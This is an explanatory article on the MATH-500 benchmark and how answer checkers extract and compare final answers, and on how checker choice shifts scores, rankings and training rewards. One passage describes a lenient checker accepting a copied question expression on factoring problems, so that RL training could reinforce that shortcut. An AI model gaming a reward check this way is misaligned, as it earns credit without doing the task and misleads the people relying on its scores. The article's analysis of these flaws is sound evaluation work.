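# MATH-500 and Final-Answer Matching as a Test and a Training Reward

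## What MATH-500 contains and what its score counts

MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions that researchers use to measure how well language models solve mathematics. The model writes a solution that ends with a final answer. A program compares that answer with the problem's stored answer, called the reference answer, and returns 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. This result is called the answer match, and the MATH-500 score is the share of answers that receive a 1.

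Developers also use the result of answer matching as a training reward, since a computer can check large numbers of answers with very little computation. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts practice problems repeatedly, and the training procedure raises the probability of solutions whose final answers match the reference answers. A fault in the comparison can therefore distort both a finished model's score and what the next model learns.

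### The MATH dataset

All 500 problems come from MATH, a collection of 12,500 that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). They set aside 7,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing. The sources include the AMC 10 and AMC 12, two national contests for American high-school students, and the AIME, a harder exam for the top scorers in those contests. Most of the problems require some trick or heuristic beyond standard classroom methods.

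Every problem has a subject label (prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra or precalculus) and a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The levels follow the practice of Art of Problem Solving, an online community for competition mathematics. They are relative to the subject, so they compare poorly across subjects. For example, simplifying √242 is a level 4 problem in prealgebra, while one level 5 problem in intermediate algebra is to find a seventh value of a degree 5 polynomial from six given values.

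Each problem also has a worked solution that ends with a final answer inside the command `\boxed{}`. The solutions are written in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. Diagrams are written as code in the drawing language Asymptote, so a text-only model can attempt geometry problems.

The boxed answer makes automatic scoring possible. Much earlier work on machine reasoning in mathematics relied on formal theorem provers, which check every step of a proof but need it written in a special language. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted problems in ordinary mathematical prose. They set formatting conventions for the answers so that a program could score them by comparing two short strings, and they judged that the conventions covered nearly all the ways equivalent answers can be written differently.

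### How the 500 arose

MATH-500 is a by-product of an OpenAI experiment. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared reward models (models that score solutions) trained on final answers with reward models trained on individual steps. For the second kind, the team paid people to label steps as good or bad, collecting about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. As the project grew, the labellers began to see several solutions to the same training problem, and the team worried about overfitting to the original 7,500 training problems. So they moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training set and evaluated only on the remaining 500.

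They chose those 500 uniformly at random from the MATH test set, without screening for difficulty, clear wording or errors. Descriptions of the benchmark sometimes suggest otherwise. For example, EvalScope's *MATH-500*, a documentation page for an evaluation toolkit, describes the problems as "carefully selected". Because the draw was random, the sample should have roughly the same share of ambiguous questions and faulty reference answers as the full test set, which matters to anyone grading answers.

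OpenAI's enlarged training set of 12,000 problems includes nine tenths of the original test set. MATH-500 is still a fair test for a model trained on this set, but the model's score on the full 5,000 test problems, or on other subsets of them such as the level 5 problems, means very little. A training set described only as "MATH" could follow the original split or OpenAI's, and the quickest way to tell is to check whether it has 7,500 or 12,000 problems.

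Labre (2026) broke the 500 problems down by subject and level in *Ontology-Guided Neuro-Symbolic Inference*. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the number of problems in each subject for the full test set. Its figure of 564 for precalculus would bring the total to 5,018 instead of 5,000, so the last two digits were probably swapped and the correct figure is 546.

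| Subject | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | MATH-500 | Share of MATH-500 | Share of full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 17 | 21 | 26 | 30 | 30 | 124 | 24.8% | 23.7% |
| Intermediate algebra | 7 | 12 | 19 | 23 | 36 | 97 | 19.4% | 18.1% |
| Prealgebra | 7 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 19 | 82 | 16.4% | 17.4% |
| Number theory | 5 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 12 | 62 | 12.4% | 10.8% |
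| Precalculus | 3 | 13 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 56 | 11.2% | 10.9% |
| Geometry | 2 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 41 | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| Counting and probability | 2 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 12 | 38 | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| All subjects | 43 | 90 | 105 | 128 | 134 | 500 | 100% | 100% |

The sample slightly underrepresents geometry and counting and slightly overrepresents number theory, but uniform random sampling routinely produces gaps of this size. Slightly more than half of the problems (262) are at level 4 or 5. The three subjects with "algebra" in their names make up 303 of the 500 problems, so the overall score largely measures algebra. Finer breakdowns can leave very few problems in a category. For example, there are only two level 1 geometry problems, so a model that gets one of them wrong scores 50% in that category.

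### What an answer looks like

Many reference answers are plain integers. For example, one level 3 number theory problem is to find how many positive divisors 196 has, and the reference answer is 9. Once the program has found a response's final answer, comparing it with the reference is trivial.

Other problems have expressions as answers. One level 5 intermediate algebra problem defines p as the sum of 1/k² over all positive integers k, and q as the sum of 1/k³. The task is to write the double sum of 1/(j + k)³ over all positive integers j and k in terms of p and q. For any positive integer n, n − 1 pairs (j, k) add up to n, so the double sum equals the sum of (n − 1)/n³, which is p − q. The stored answer is the string "p - q". A model could also correctly write −q + p, so the checker has to treat the two as equal.

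Some answers are hardly mathematical. In one level 2 algebra problem, the solver uses a graph of a cross-country team's training run to find which student had the greatest average speed. The reference answer is the name Evelyn, wrapped in a LaTeX command for text. Other answers in the set include a pair of polar coordinates, a complex number, an angle with a degree sign, and a comma-separated list of roots.

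None of the 500 asks for a proof as its answer, because a proof has no short string to compare it with.

### What the score counts

A typical prompt, such as EvalScope's standard one, contains the problem and instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`. In the simplest set-up, the model answers each problem once and the score is the number of matches divided by 500, so each problem is worth 0.2 percentage points.

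However, most models choose their words partly at random, so they may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore often sample several solutions per problem and average the results. This average is called pass@1, the share of problems that a single sampled solution solves. If a model makes k attempts at each problem and c of them match, the problem contributes c/k, so a problem solved in three of five attempts contributes 0.6. Pass@1 is the mean of these fractions over the 500 problems. Liquid AI's *MATH-500*, a 2026 description of a scoring protocol, specifies five attempts per problem, or 2,500 solutions per model, and divides the number of correct solutions by 2,500.

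People report MATH-500 results using pass@1 and several more generous measures that are easy to confuse with it. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Majority voting grades only the most common answer across attempts, and best-of-N selection grades one solution that a second model picks from N candidates.

Under any of these measures, the steps of the solution and the clarity of the explanation do not affect the score. A response that correctly guesses p − q gets the same 1 as one that derives it carefully. If a derivation is correct until a slip in the last line, it gets a 0, as nonsense would. Liquid AI's protocol even deletes the model's marked reasoning block before grading. Grading also does not use the worked solutions in the dataset.

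### How the verdict can go wrong

A rule-based checker usually decides whether the answers match. It applies hand-written rules for notation and often uses computer algebra to test whether two expressions are equal. Liquid AI's checker, for instance, accepts an exact match and otherwise tests for mathematical equivalence, so 1/2 and 0.5 can match. Some evaluators add a model judge, a second language model that decides whether the answer is correct.

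One problem in the set shows how a rule-based checker can err in both directions. The problem is to find the product of 6 and 7 in base 8, with both factors also in base 8. The product is 42 in decimal, or 52 in base 8, and the reference answer includes the base as a subscript, 52₈. An answer of 52 is correct because the question fixes the base, but a checker that compares the strings literally will reject it. If the programmer makes the checker ignore subscripts, it will accept 52 but also 52₁₀, which is wrong because it means decimal fifty-two. The first error, a false rejection, lowers the checker's recall, which is the share of correct answers it accepts. The second, a false acceptance, lowers its precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

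An unsound solution reaches the correct final answer through incorrect reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues gave an early example, in which the problem is to find the minimum of (a² + b²)/(a − b) given that a > b > 0 and ab = 8. Since a² + b² = (a − b)² + 16, the quotient equals (a − b) + 16/(a − b), which is never less than 8 and reaches 8 when a − b = 4. The language model GPT-2 wrote a series of inequalities that do not follow from one another, arrived at an expression in an undetermined quantity s, and declared it equal to 8. The answer match is 1, and the checker is correct, because the answer is 8. A better checker would reduce false acceptances but would not change this solution's score, because the final answer does not show how the model reached it.

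The literature uses "false positive" in two senses. Lightman and colleagues mean an unsound solution that reaches the right answer, while work on checkers usually means a wrong answer that the checker accepted. A reported false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers counted.

### Scores from 2021 to GPT-5

When MATH was released, Hendrycks and colleagues measured language models' accuracy on the full test set at between 3.0% and 6.9%. The best result came from a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with extra training on exercises and worked solutions. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters but without that training, reached 5.2%. These models gave their answers directly, and asking the best GPT-2 to write out a solution first lowered its accuracy to 5.3%. The researchers extrapolated from the trend in model size to estimate that 40% accuracy would take about 10³⁵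 parameters, and concluded that progress would need new algorithms.

Hendrycks and colleagues also gave six university students one hour to solve 20 random test problems without a calculator. A participant who did not like mathematics solved 8 (40%), three others solved 13, 14 and 15, and two solved 18 (90%). One of the two who solved 18 had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and lost marks only through arithmetic errors. Later comparisons with "human performance" on MATH often rest on these numbers. They are weak evidence, because four of the six participants had co-written the paper and the time limit alone may have lowered some scores. Hendrycks and colleagues offered the figures as a rough guide and said that experts could in theory score 100% given enough time.

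Two years later Lightman and colleagues reported 78.2% on the 500 problems. This was a best-of-N result, in which a model built on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, a reward model trained on step labels ranked them, and the grader checked only the top one. The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *MATH-500* lists later scores, including 60.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024. GPT-4o had a single attempt per problem, so its score is not directly comparable with the 78.2%. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 94.8% in the same year, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 97.3% in 2025, as a pass@1 estimate from 64 samples per problem. According to the same article, by September 2024 OpenAI no longer considered MATH effective for telling the leading models apart. Some of the rise may also reflect contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in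 training data, since the problems have been online for years.

The highest scores now listed on *MATH-500 Benchmark*, a results page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, are 99.4% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and 99.2% for both o3 and Grok 3 mini Reasoning. All three models date from 2025. On 500 problems, these scores correspond to three misses for GPT-5 and four for each of the others, so a single false rejection or faulty reference answer could account for the gap between first and second place.

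## How a final answer is extracted and compared

Suppose a problem's reference answer is one half, stored as the LaTeX string `\frac{1}{2}`. One model answers `\dfrac{1}{2}`, which prints the same fraction in a larger size. Another answers 0.5, and a third answers 2/4. All three are correct, but some checkers accept all of them and others accept only one or two.

The prompt specifies how the model should mark its final answer. A checker then extracts the marked answer from the response and normalizes it, which means rewriting variations in notation into one standard form. Many checkers next parse the normalized string into an algebraic expression that software can calculate with. Finally, the checker compares the answer with the reference. An error at one stage carries through to the later ones. For example, if the checker extracts only half of the answer, the later stages can't recover the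 missing half.

### Finding the answer in the response

EvalScope's default prompt asks for a `\boxed{}` answer without showing any worked examples, which is usually enough for a model trained to follow instructions. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) had to show the format as well, because Google's Minerva had only learned to continue text. Their prompt began with four solved problems, each ending with the phrase "The final answer is", the answer itself, and the sentence "I hope it is correct." The program then searched Minerva's output for the same pattern. The closing sentence shows where the answer stops, which a full stop alone would not do because an answer can contain a decimal point.

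Boxed answers often contain braces, so a program that reads up to the first closing brace would take only `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`. Graders avoid this by counting opening and closing braces until they balance. A response may also contain several boxes. In one solution, Minerva boxed n = 11, then m = 7, and finally the requested sum, 18. Graders usually take the last box, which works here but would miss one root if a model boxed two roots separately.

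Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, an open-source checking library, searches more flexibly. It tries a series of patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general, and checks later matches before earlier ones. The first match that it can convert into an algebraic expression becomes the answer. This recovers answers that aren't in the requested format, but it can also pick up text that wasn't given as an answer. For example, a search for multiple-choice letters will often find a stray A or B in the working. Hugging Face therefore still recommends asking for a boxed answer and giving boxes the highest priority.

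A small error in the pattern used to extract an answer can make the later comparison fail. In *Min-k Sampling*, a study of how models choose their next word, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) told models to end with "The final answer is" and the answer. The pattern printed in the paper captures the text after that phrase up to the first full stop, so it would capture only 0 from "The final answer is 0.5". The team's procedure then compares answers as decimals, but with this pattern it would compare 0 instead of 0.5. The released code may handle this case differently.

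Evaluators also have to decide what to do when a response contains no answer, often because the model ran into its length limit. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), a study of how to detect models' errors, counts a response without a box as wrong but leaves out responses that the length limit cut off. On the full MATH test set, the limit cut off 534 of the 5,000 responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The model got 50.6% of the remaining problems right, but its accuracy falls to 45.2% if the cut-off responses count as wrong. Lightman and colleagues also discarded any solution that had not reached an answer within 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *PRM800K* (2023), the repository of labels and grading code that accompanies their paper.

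### Comparing strings, numbers and expressions

Once the program has extracted the answer, it normalizes that answer and the reference answer by removing characters that have no mathematical meaning, such as spaces, the dollar signs around a LaTeX formula, or the comma in 1,000. The simplest checkers then compare the two strings character by character. This is fast and predictable, but it recognizes only the variations that the programmer foresaw.

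A numerical comparison evaluates both answers as decimals and tests whether they agree within some tolerance. It can match 1/3 with 0.333333, but it cannot directly handle an answer with free variables, such as p − q.

A symbolic comparison covers both cases. The checker passes the strings to computer algebra software, usually the free Python library SymPy. SymPy parses them, subtracts one from the other and simplifies the difference. If the result is zero, the answers are equal. For example, the difference between 1/√3 and √3/3 simplifies to zero, although the strings differ.

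Simplification relies on heuristics, so it can fail to show that a difference is zero, or run for a long time. No algorithm can decide whether every expression that uses functions such as sine and absolute value equals zero, so better software cannot remove this problem completely. Checkers therefore set time limits and usually treat an unresolved pair as unequal.

### The original MATH rules

Hendrycks and colleagues set detailed formatting conventions for the reference answers. Probabilities are written as simplified fractions, and coefficients have no multiplication sign (5x, not 5*x). Expressions with several variables list them in alphabetical order, and polynomials run from the highest power to the lowest. A model trained on the dataset's practice problems could learn these conventions, but a model given the problems for the first time in a test may not follow them.

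The model's answer must match the reference answer exactly, except for some differences in form. The comparison ignores spaces, treats the different LaTeX commands for fractions as equivalent, and accepts answers with or without units. It also accepts the factors of a polynomial in any order, so 4(x − 1)(x + 1) matches 4(x + 1)(x − 1), and equates some common ways of writing the same number, such as 0.5 and 1/2.

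Under these rules, `\dfrac{1}{2}` and 0.5 both match the reference `\frac{1}{2}`, but 2/4 does not because no rule reduces fractions. Similarly, −q + p does not match the reference p − q from the double-sum problem because the terms are in a different order.

### Minerva's procedure

Lewkowycz and colleagues combined a longer normalization step with SymPy. Their code keeps only the text after the last equals sign, so "x = 5" becomes 5. It expands shorthand such as `\frac12`, removes commas from large numbers and deletes units and other words that appear on a list. The team built the list by looking through reference answers and the output of two models, and some entries, such as "meals" and "childrentickets", evidently came from individual problems.

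Deleting every word on a list like this can corrupt LaTeX commands. The code removes "ft", for feet, wherever it occurs, including inside `\left`, a LaTeX command for brackets that adjust their size. After normalization, `\left(3, 4\right)` begins with `\le(`. The reference and the response still match if both use `\left`, because both are changed in the same way. If the reference uses `\left` and the response has ordinary brackets, the strings differ, and SymPy is unlikely to find them equal because `\le` is the LaTeX command for "less than or equal to".

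If the normalized strings differ, the checker subtracts one answer from the other and gives SymPy five seconds to simplify the result to zero. All three versions of one half pass this test. On the full MATH test set, adding SymPy raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva went from 26.5% to 27.6%, or about 55 more problems out of 5,000. String matching after normalization had already found most of the correct answers. But the models in this comparison scored below 45%, so the gain could be different for current models, which solve nearly all of the problems.

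### OpenAI's PRM800K grader

The grader in *PRM800K* uses SymPy more sparingly. Its developers call it conservative and say it sometimes rejects correct answers, though less often than the MATH rules do, and might sometimes accept wrong ones.

The grader starts with the MATH normalization and accepts the answer if the strings match, so it is never stricter than those rules. Otherwise it applies a normalization of its own, compares the strings again, and turns to SymPy only if several conditions hold. The code, which *Math Grader*, the documentation of another software package, reproduces with comments, sets these conditions:

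- If both answers are fractions of whole numbers, the strings must be identical. A comment in the code explains that unreduced fractions should not count as correct. The grader therefore rejects 2/4, although it accepts 0.5.
- If one answer is an integer and the other is not, the grader rejects the pair without doing any algebra. For a reference answer of 2, it rejects 4/2, √4 and 1 + 1.
- Ordered pairs and intervals must have the same brackets, and the grader compares their elements one by one, in order.
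- If the two expressions together contain more than two different letters, the grader does not use SymPy.

According to the comments, the integer rule rejects decimal equivalents, but 2.0 still passes because the normalization step turns it into 2 before the rule is applied.

The limit on letters is meant to keep SymPy from hanging on complicated input, but it also excludes some simple answers. An answer such as p − q is right at the limit. The code ignores only the names `sqrt` and `frac` when it counts, so the letters of every other function name count as unknowns. An answer with sin x contains s, i, n and x, which is too many. If the reference is sin x + 1, the grader rejects the equivalent answer 1 + sin x.

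Even a conservative grader can accept a wrong answer. The dataset stores 52₈, the reference answer to the base-8 multiplication problem, as `52_8`. Python ignores an underscore between two digits when it converts text to a number, so the grader's normalization turns `52_8` into 528. An answer of 528 would therefore get a 1, while the correct answer, 52, gets a 0.

### Math-Verify

Hugging Face's library accepts the widest range of notation. It converts both answers into SymPy objects and compares them according to their type. Sets match if they have the same elements, so {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} matches {1, 2, 3, 4}. The library compares intervals by their endpoints, and matrices by their dimensions and then their individual entries. An inequality matches the same inequality written in reverse, so a ≤ b matches b ≥ a.

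For numbers and ordinary expressions, Math-Verify first checks whether the two answers are numerically equal to a configurable precision, then whether their difference simplifies to zero. CAMEL-AI, an open-source framework for building AI agents, uses the library with a default of six decimal places, so 0.333333 matches 1/3 but 0.3333 does not. Checkers also interpret notation differently. Math-Verify reads 10% as 0.1, whereas OpenAI's grader deletes the percent sign and reads 10.

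Math-Verify's verdict can depend on which answer is the reference. If the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2 and the model answers with the interval (1, 2), Math-Verify accepts the answer. If the reference is the interval and the model answers with the inequality, it rejects the answer. Hugging Face made this choice because many problems ask the solver to solve an inequality, and a model could otherwise get credit by copying the inequality from the question. A setting allows the comparison in both directions.

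The other case concerns chains of equations. If the reference is 101, the library accepts the response a + 2z = 2z + a = 101 because the chain ends in the right number, but if the chain is the reference, it rejects a bare 101. The library cannot easily distinguish an equation that is itself the answer from working that leads to one, so it uses the form of the reference to decide. This relies on someone having cleaned the references beforehand.

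The programmer therefore has to pass the reference as the function's first argument. Swapping the two arguments raises no error but changes the verdict on some problems.

### Where the four checkers disagree

The verdicts below follow from each checker's published rules or code.

| Reference | Response | MATH rules | Minerva | PRM800K | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `\dfrac{1}{2}` | accept | accept | accept | accept |
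| `\frac{1}{2}` | 0.5 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | 2/4 | reject | accept | reject | accept |
| p − q | −q + p | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| (x − 1)² | x² − 2x + 1 | reject | accept | accept | accept |

Rejecting −q + p is plainly a mistake, but whether to accept 2/4 depends on the question. It is correct if the problem asks for a probability, but incomplete if the problem asks for a fraction in lowest terms.

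The last row is more serious. Suppose the problem is to factor x² − 2x + 1, so the reference is (x − 1)². A model that copies x² − 2x + 1 from the question has not factored anything, but all three checkers that use SymPy accept the copy because the difference between the two expressions simplifies to zero. The same weakness affects any task that asks for a change of form, such as expanding a product, simplifying a fraction or rationalizing a denominator.

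String comparison avoids this error but makes others. The MATH rules reject the factorization (1 − x)², which is also correct, because it is a different string from the reference answer. Neither approach can get all such problems right, because the checker receives only the two answers and not the question, which determines whether the form matters. Math-Verify's rule for inequalities is an attempt to infer the task from the form of the reference answer, and it works for that one type of problem.

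Other kinds of leniency also lead checkers to accept wrong answers. A checker that deletes units will accept 50 meters for 50 centimeters. Some graders based on the MATH and OpenAI code compare numbers with a tolerance of one part in 10,000, so they accept 10,001 for a counting problem whose answer is 10,000. To allow for percentages, they also accept an answer that is off by a factor of 100, such as 50 for 0.5.

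This matters more in training than in a test. In a test, few models are likely to answer a factoring problem by repeating the question, so a lenient checker may make fewer mistakes overall than a strict one. In training, a model that happens to copy the expression once gets a reward and becomes more likely to do it again. For rewards, Hugging Face recommends turning off the steps that repair malformed LaTeX, so that the model has to write valid LaTeX itself.

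### Practice in 2026

Researchers have not settled on one procedure. Gulati and Wunder normalize the LaTeX and compare strings. They accept `\dfrac{1}{2}` and `\frac12` for `\frac{1}{2}` but reject 0.5, because they compare values numerically only when both answers are plain numbers, such as 64 and 64.0. They acknowledge that this rule may mislabel equivalent answers, and they did not test how a symbolic comparison would change their results. Their labels also serve as training data for an error detector, which will learn to treat some correct answers as errors.

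Ding and colleagues also compare normalized strings, but if the strings differ, they convert both answers to decimals and accept a match within a very small tolerance. This step is evidently meant to let 0.5 match 1/2. They do not specify how a fraction becomes a decimal, and Python's standard conversion fails on the text "1/2", so whether the two match depends on details of the code.

These differences are not clear from the usual labels. Ding and colleagues call their metric "exact match" even though it includes a numerical tolerance, and Hendrycks and colleagues used the same term for normalized string comparison. EvalScope describes its method as "numeric equivalence checking", which does not specify how it handles an answer such as p − q.

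### What to state with a score

Two MATH-500 scores are comparable only if the same procedure produced them, or if someone has checked that the differences do not matter. A reader needs the following information to judge that:

- the exact prompt, including any worked examples
- the extraction rule, and how the evaluators counted responses that were cut off or had no marked answer
- the comparison method, with any numerical tolerance, time limit and non-default settings
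- the name and version of the checking library, and of SymPy if the checker uses it

Version numbers matter because the libraries change. The piwheels page *math-verify* lists 17 releases of the package between January 2025 and January 2026, 15 of them in the first six weeks. Version 0.6.0, for example, changed how the library handles answers that contain an equals sign. An adequate statement can still be short: "No worked examples; prompt in the appendix; last `\boxed{}` only, missing or cut-off answers counted as wrong; Math-Verify 0.9.0 with default settings." Publishing the raw responses as well would let others regrade them with a different checker.

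## Correct answers that the checker rejects

When a rule-based checker errs on mathematics, it usually rejects a correct answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment on MATH-500 in which one such checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. At that rate, a model that solved 95% of the problems would score about 85%.

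Models write their answers differently, so the same checker can reject almost none of one model's correct answers and most of another's. This can change how the models rank. The ranking would not change if every model lost the same share of its correct answers.

### Where the rejection happens

A correct answer can fail because the checker does not find it, cannot parse it, or does not recognize it as equal to the reference. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives real examples of each and explains why the company replaced the checker behind its public ranking of open models. The old checker looked for Minerva's closing phrase, "Final answer is", and passed the text after it to SymPy.

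| Stage | Text in the response | What the old checker did |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars" | found no answer, because the phrase was missing |
| Parsing | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | failed to convert the union of two intervals |
| Parsing | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | converted the equation to 0 |
| Comparison | k = 1, compared with 1 | judged the two unequal |

The remedy depends on the stage, and the equation in the third row is especially easy to misdiagnose because parsing seemed to succeed. The log would show an ordinary mismatch between 0 and the reference, so finding the cause requires checking the parsed expression as well as the verdict.

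Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured such failures without any human grading. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic and the rest from MATH and other datasets, and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`. Every rewrite is correct by construction, so every rejection is an error. The acceptance rates were:

- 95.2% for a string normalizer from the DeepSeek-Math project
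- 87.3% for a checker that tries strings, then decimals, then SymPy
- 79.9% for Math-Verify when it searches for LaTeX
- 53.8% for Math-Verify when it searches only for plain expressions

Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle, so these rates do not rank the checkers fairly. The string normalizer rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, but Xin did not count those rejections against it.

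The checkers also failed for different reasons. The checker with SymPy failed to accept a correct answer only when the input made it crash or time out. Math-Verify always returned a verdict, and in its LaTeX mode 93.0% of the false rejections involved white space or punctuation. For example, it accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. This may not matter much in practice, since a model that boxes its answer usually puts the full stop outside the braces. Xin measured these rates on a fixed list of rewrites, and models do not produce all of them equally often.

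### The Open LLM Leaderboard

In February 2025 Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted to its leaderboard, using Math-Verify in place of the old checker. The mathematics task, MATH-Hard, consists of 1,324 level 5 problems from MATH. Scores on it rose by an average of 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points.

The gains varied widely by model and subject. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, mainly because these models box their answers and the old checker could not extract them. Algebra gained the most of any subject (8.27 points), followed by prealgebra (6.93), and a few models gained nearly 90 points in these subjects. Hugging Face attributes these gains to questions whose answers are matrices or sets of several solutions.

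The top 20 on MATH-Hard changed almost completely. Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead, and models derived from Qwen took nearly all the places just below them. In the overall ranking, which combines MATH-Hard with other tasks, the top four models stayed the same, but many others rose by 200 places or more.

The old scores measured both mathematics and format-following. The prompt showed the required phrase in five worked examples, so a model that left it out had failed to follow the format. But someone using the scores to choose a model for mathematics would have passed over DeepSeek models that had solved the problems. Hugging Face did not report checking the newly accepted answers by hand, so a few of the 61 may be wrong.

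Outsiders could not always reproduce the posted scores either. In *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user ran the public evaluation software on AceMath-1.5B-Instruct. The results, which come to about 30% overall, did not match the leaderboard, and the user asked for the exact software version and options.

### One set of Qwen3 responses, three scores

The leaderboard figures average over thousands of models. The blog post *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (May 2026) isolates the checker's effect by scoring the same responses with different checkers. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B each attempted every MATH-500 problem eight times, giving 4,000 responses per model. The post calls these models "base" because the team had not yet trained them, but Alibaba had already trained them to reason at length and box their answers.

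The prompt asked for something else, a last line of the form "Answer: …". The models often wrote only the box, or both. The team then applied three checkers:

- The line-only checker looks for "Answer:" in the last 300 characters and compares normalized strings.
- The line-or-box checker does the same, but tries the box if it finds no such line.
- Math-Verify, with default settings, extracts the answer in its own way and compares it symbolically.

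| Model | State | Line-only | Line-or-box | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | before the team's training | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-8B | after 100 training steps | 84.97% | 85.70% | 93.00% |
| Qwen3-14B | before the team's training | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-14B | after 100 training steps | 84.17% | 84.55% | 91.00% |

For the untrained Qwen3-8B, searching the box as well as the line raised the score by 59.60 points, or 2,384 responses. Switching to Math-Verify raised it by another 18.20 points, or 728 responses. Which model scores higher also depends on the checker. Before training, the 14B model leads by 16.5 points under the line-only checker, but the 8B model leads by 6.4 points under the line-or-box checker and by 1.8 points under Math-Verify.

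The post credits the whole 18.20 points to symbolic comparison, but Math-Verify also extracts answers differently, which may account for some of them. A stricter test would give both comparison methods the same extracted strings. Still, the team scored the AIME in the same way, and those results suggest that the attribution is mostly right. AIME answers are whole numbers, so their notation hardly varies, and switching to Math-Verify added only 1.3 to 3.3 points there.

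The recovered answers include 0.5 for 1/2, 2√2 for √8, and ½(p − q) for (p − q)/2. The post also lists x² − 2x + 1 for (x − 1)². Accepting that answer would be wrong on a factoring problem, so 96.35% may be slightly too high.

*Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, an earlier post by the same group (Sang, Xu and colleagues), separates the effect of extraction from that of the prompt. The group tested four sizes of Qwen3 with long-reasoning mode off. The models scored between 80.5% and 83.3% on MATH-500 when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, but between 39.1% and 60.4% when it asked for an "Answer:" line and the checker looked only for that line. Across MATH-500 and two AIME exams, the checker missed a correct boxed answer in 18.1% of the 4B model's responses but only 2.7% of the 32B model's, perhaps because larger models follow an unfamiliar format more reliably.

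Even with these answers credited, the scores stayed well below those from the box prompt. Sang and colleagues concluded that the "Answer:" instruction also makes the models reason worse. That may be true, but the "Answer:" condition also used exact string comparison. Given the later result, some of the drop they attributed to worse reasoning could come from correct answers rejected for their unexpected notation.

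### When training changes the answer format

CRISP, the training method in the table above, teaches a model to write shorter solutions. The teacher is the same model with an instruction to be concise, and the student learns to imitate the teacher's output without that instruction. The training uses no reference answers. After 100 steps, Qwen3-8B's average MATH-500 response had shrunk from about 4,900 tokens to about 2,050.

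After training, Qwen3-8B's measured accuracy rises 66.4 points with the line-only checker and 7.6 points with the line-or-box checker, but falls 3.4 points with Math-Verify. Which checkpoint scores higher depends on the checker because the training changed how the model writes its answers. The concise model drops LaTeX formatting, so `\dfrac{1}{2}` becomes 1/2, which simple string rules can match. It also often ends with the requested "Answer:" line and no box.

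That second habit leads the line-only checker to accept more correct answers and Math-Verify to accept fewer. Without a box or other LaTeX markers, Math-Verify's default extraction recognizes only numbers and simple arithmetic after "Answer:". It misses names, option letters, and some fractions and sets. The trained model can therefore get a 0 on the cross-country problem even when it correctly answers "Evelyn" in the format the prompt requested.

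If a checker accepts no wrong answers, the score is the model's accuracy multiplied by the checker's recall on that model's responses. Suppose two checkpoints of a model each solve 96% of the problems, but the checker's recall is 81% on the first and 89% on the second because the second writes simpler notation. The second checkpoint scores 7.7 points higher without solving more problems.

Mixing checkers makes the distortion worse. Scoring the untrained 8B model with the line-only checker and the trained one with Math-Verify would show a rise from 18.55% to 93.00%, while swapping the checkers would show a fall from 96.35% to 84.97%. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* therefore recommends using one checker for every row of a comparison. This is necessary but not enough, because the table shows that the same checker's recall can still differ between rows.

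To fix this, the team ran Math-Verify a second time, with the text after "Answer:" placed in a box, and accepted a response if either run succeeded. This recovered 129 of the trained 8B model's 4,000 responses and 219 of the trained 14B model's, bringing both scores to about 96%. It added at most 0.73 points to the untrained models' scores. By this measure, the 8B model lost less than one point in training and the 14B model gained between one and two points. With Math-Verify alone, the 14B model had appeared to lose 3.5 points.

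### A hand audit of MATH-500

A similar problem affects comparisons between pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions, which developers train further to follow requests. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) scored both kinds on MATH-500 with a standard rule-based grader and with Math-Verify, then checked some of the grades by hand.

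In one audited case, the reference was the multiple-choice label `\text{(C)}`, and both checkers rejected the model's answer, C. A rule could remove the text command and the parentheses, but it would have to apply only to single letters, because parentheses have meaning in ordered pairs and intervals.

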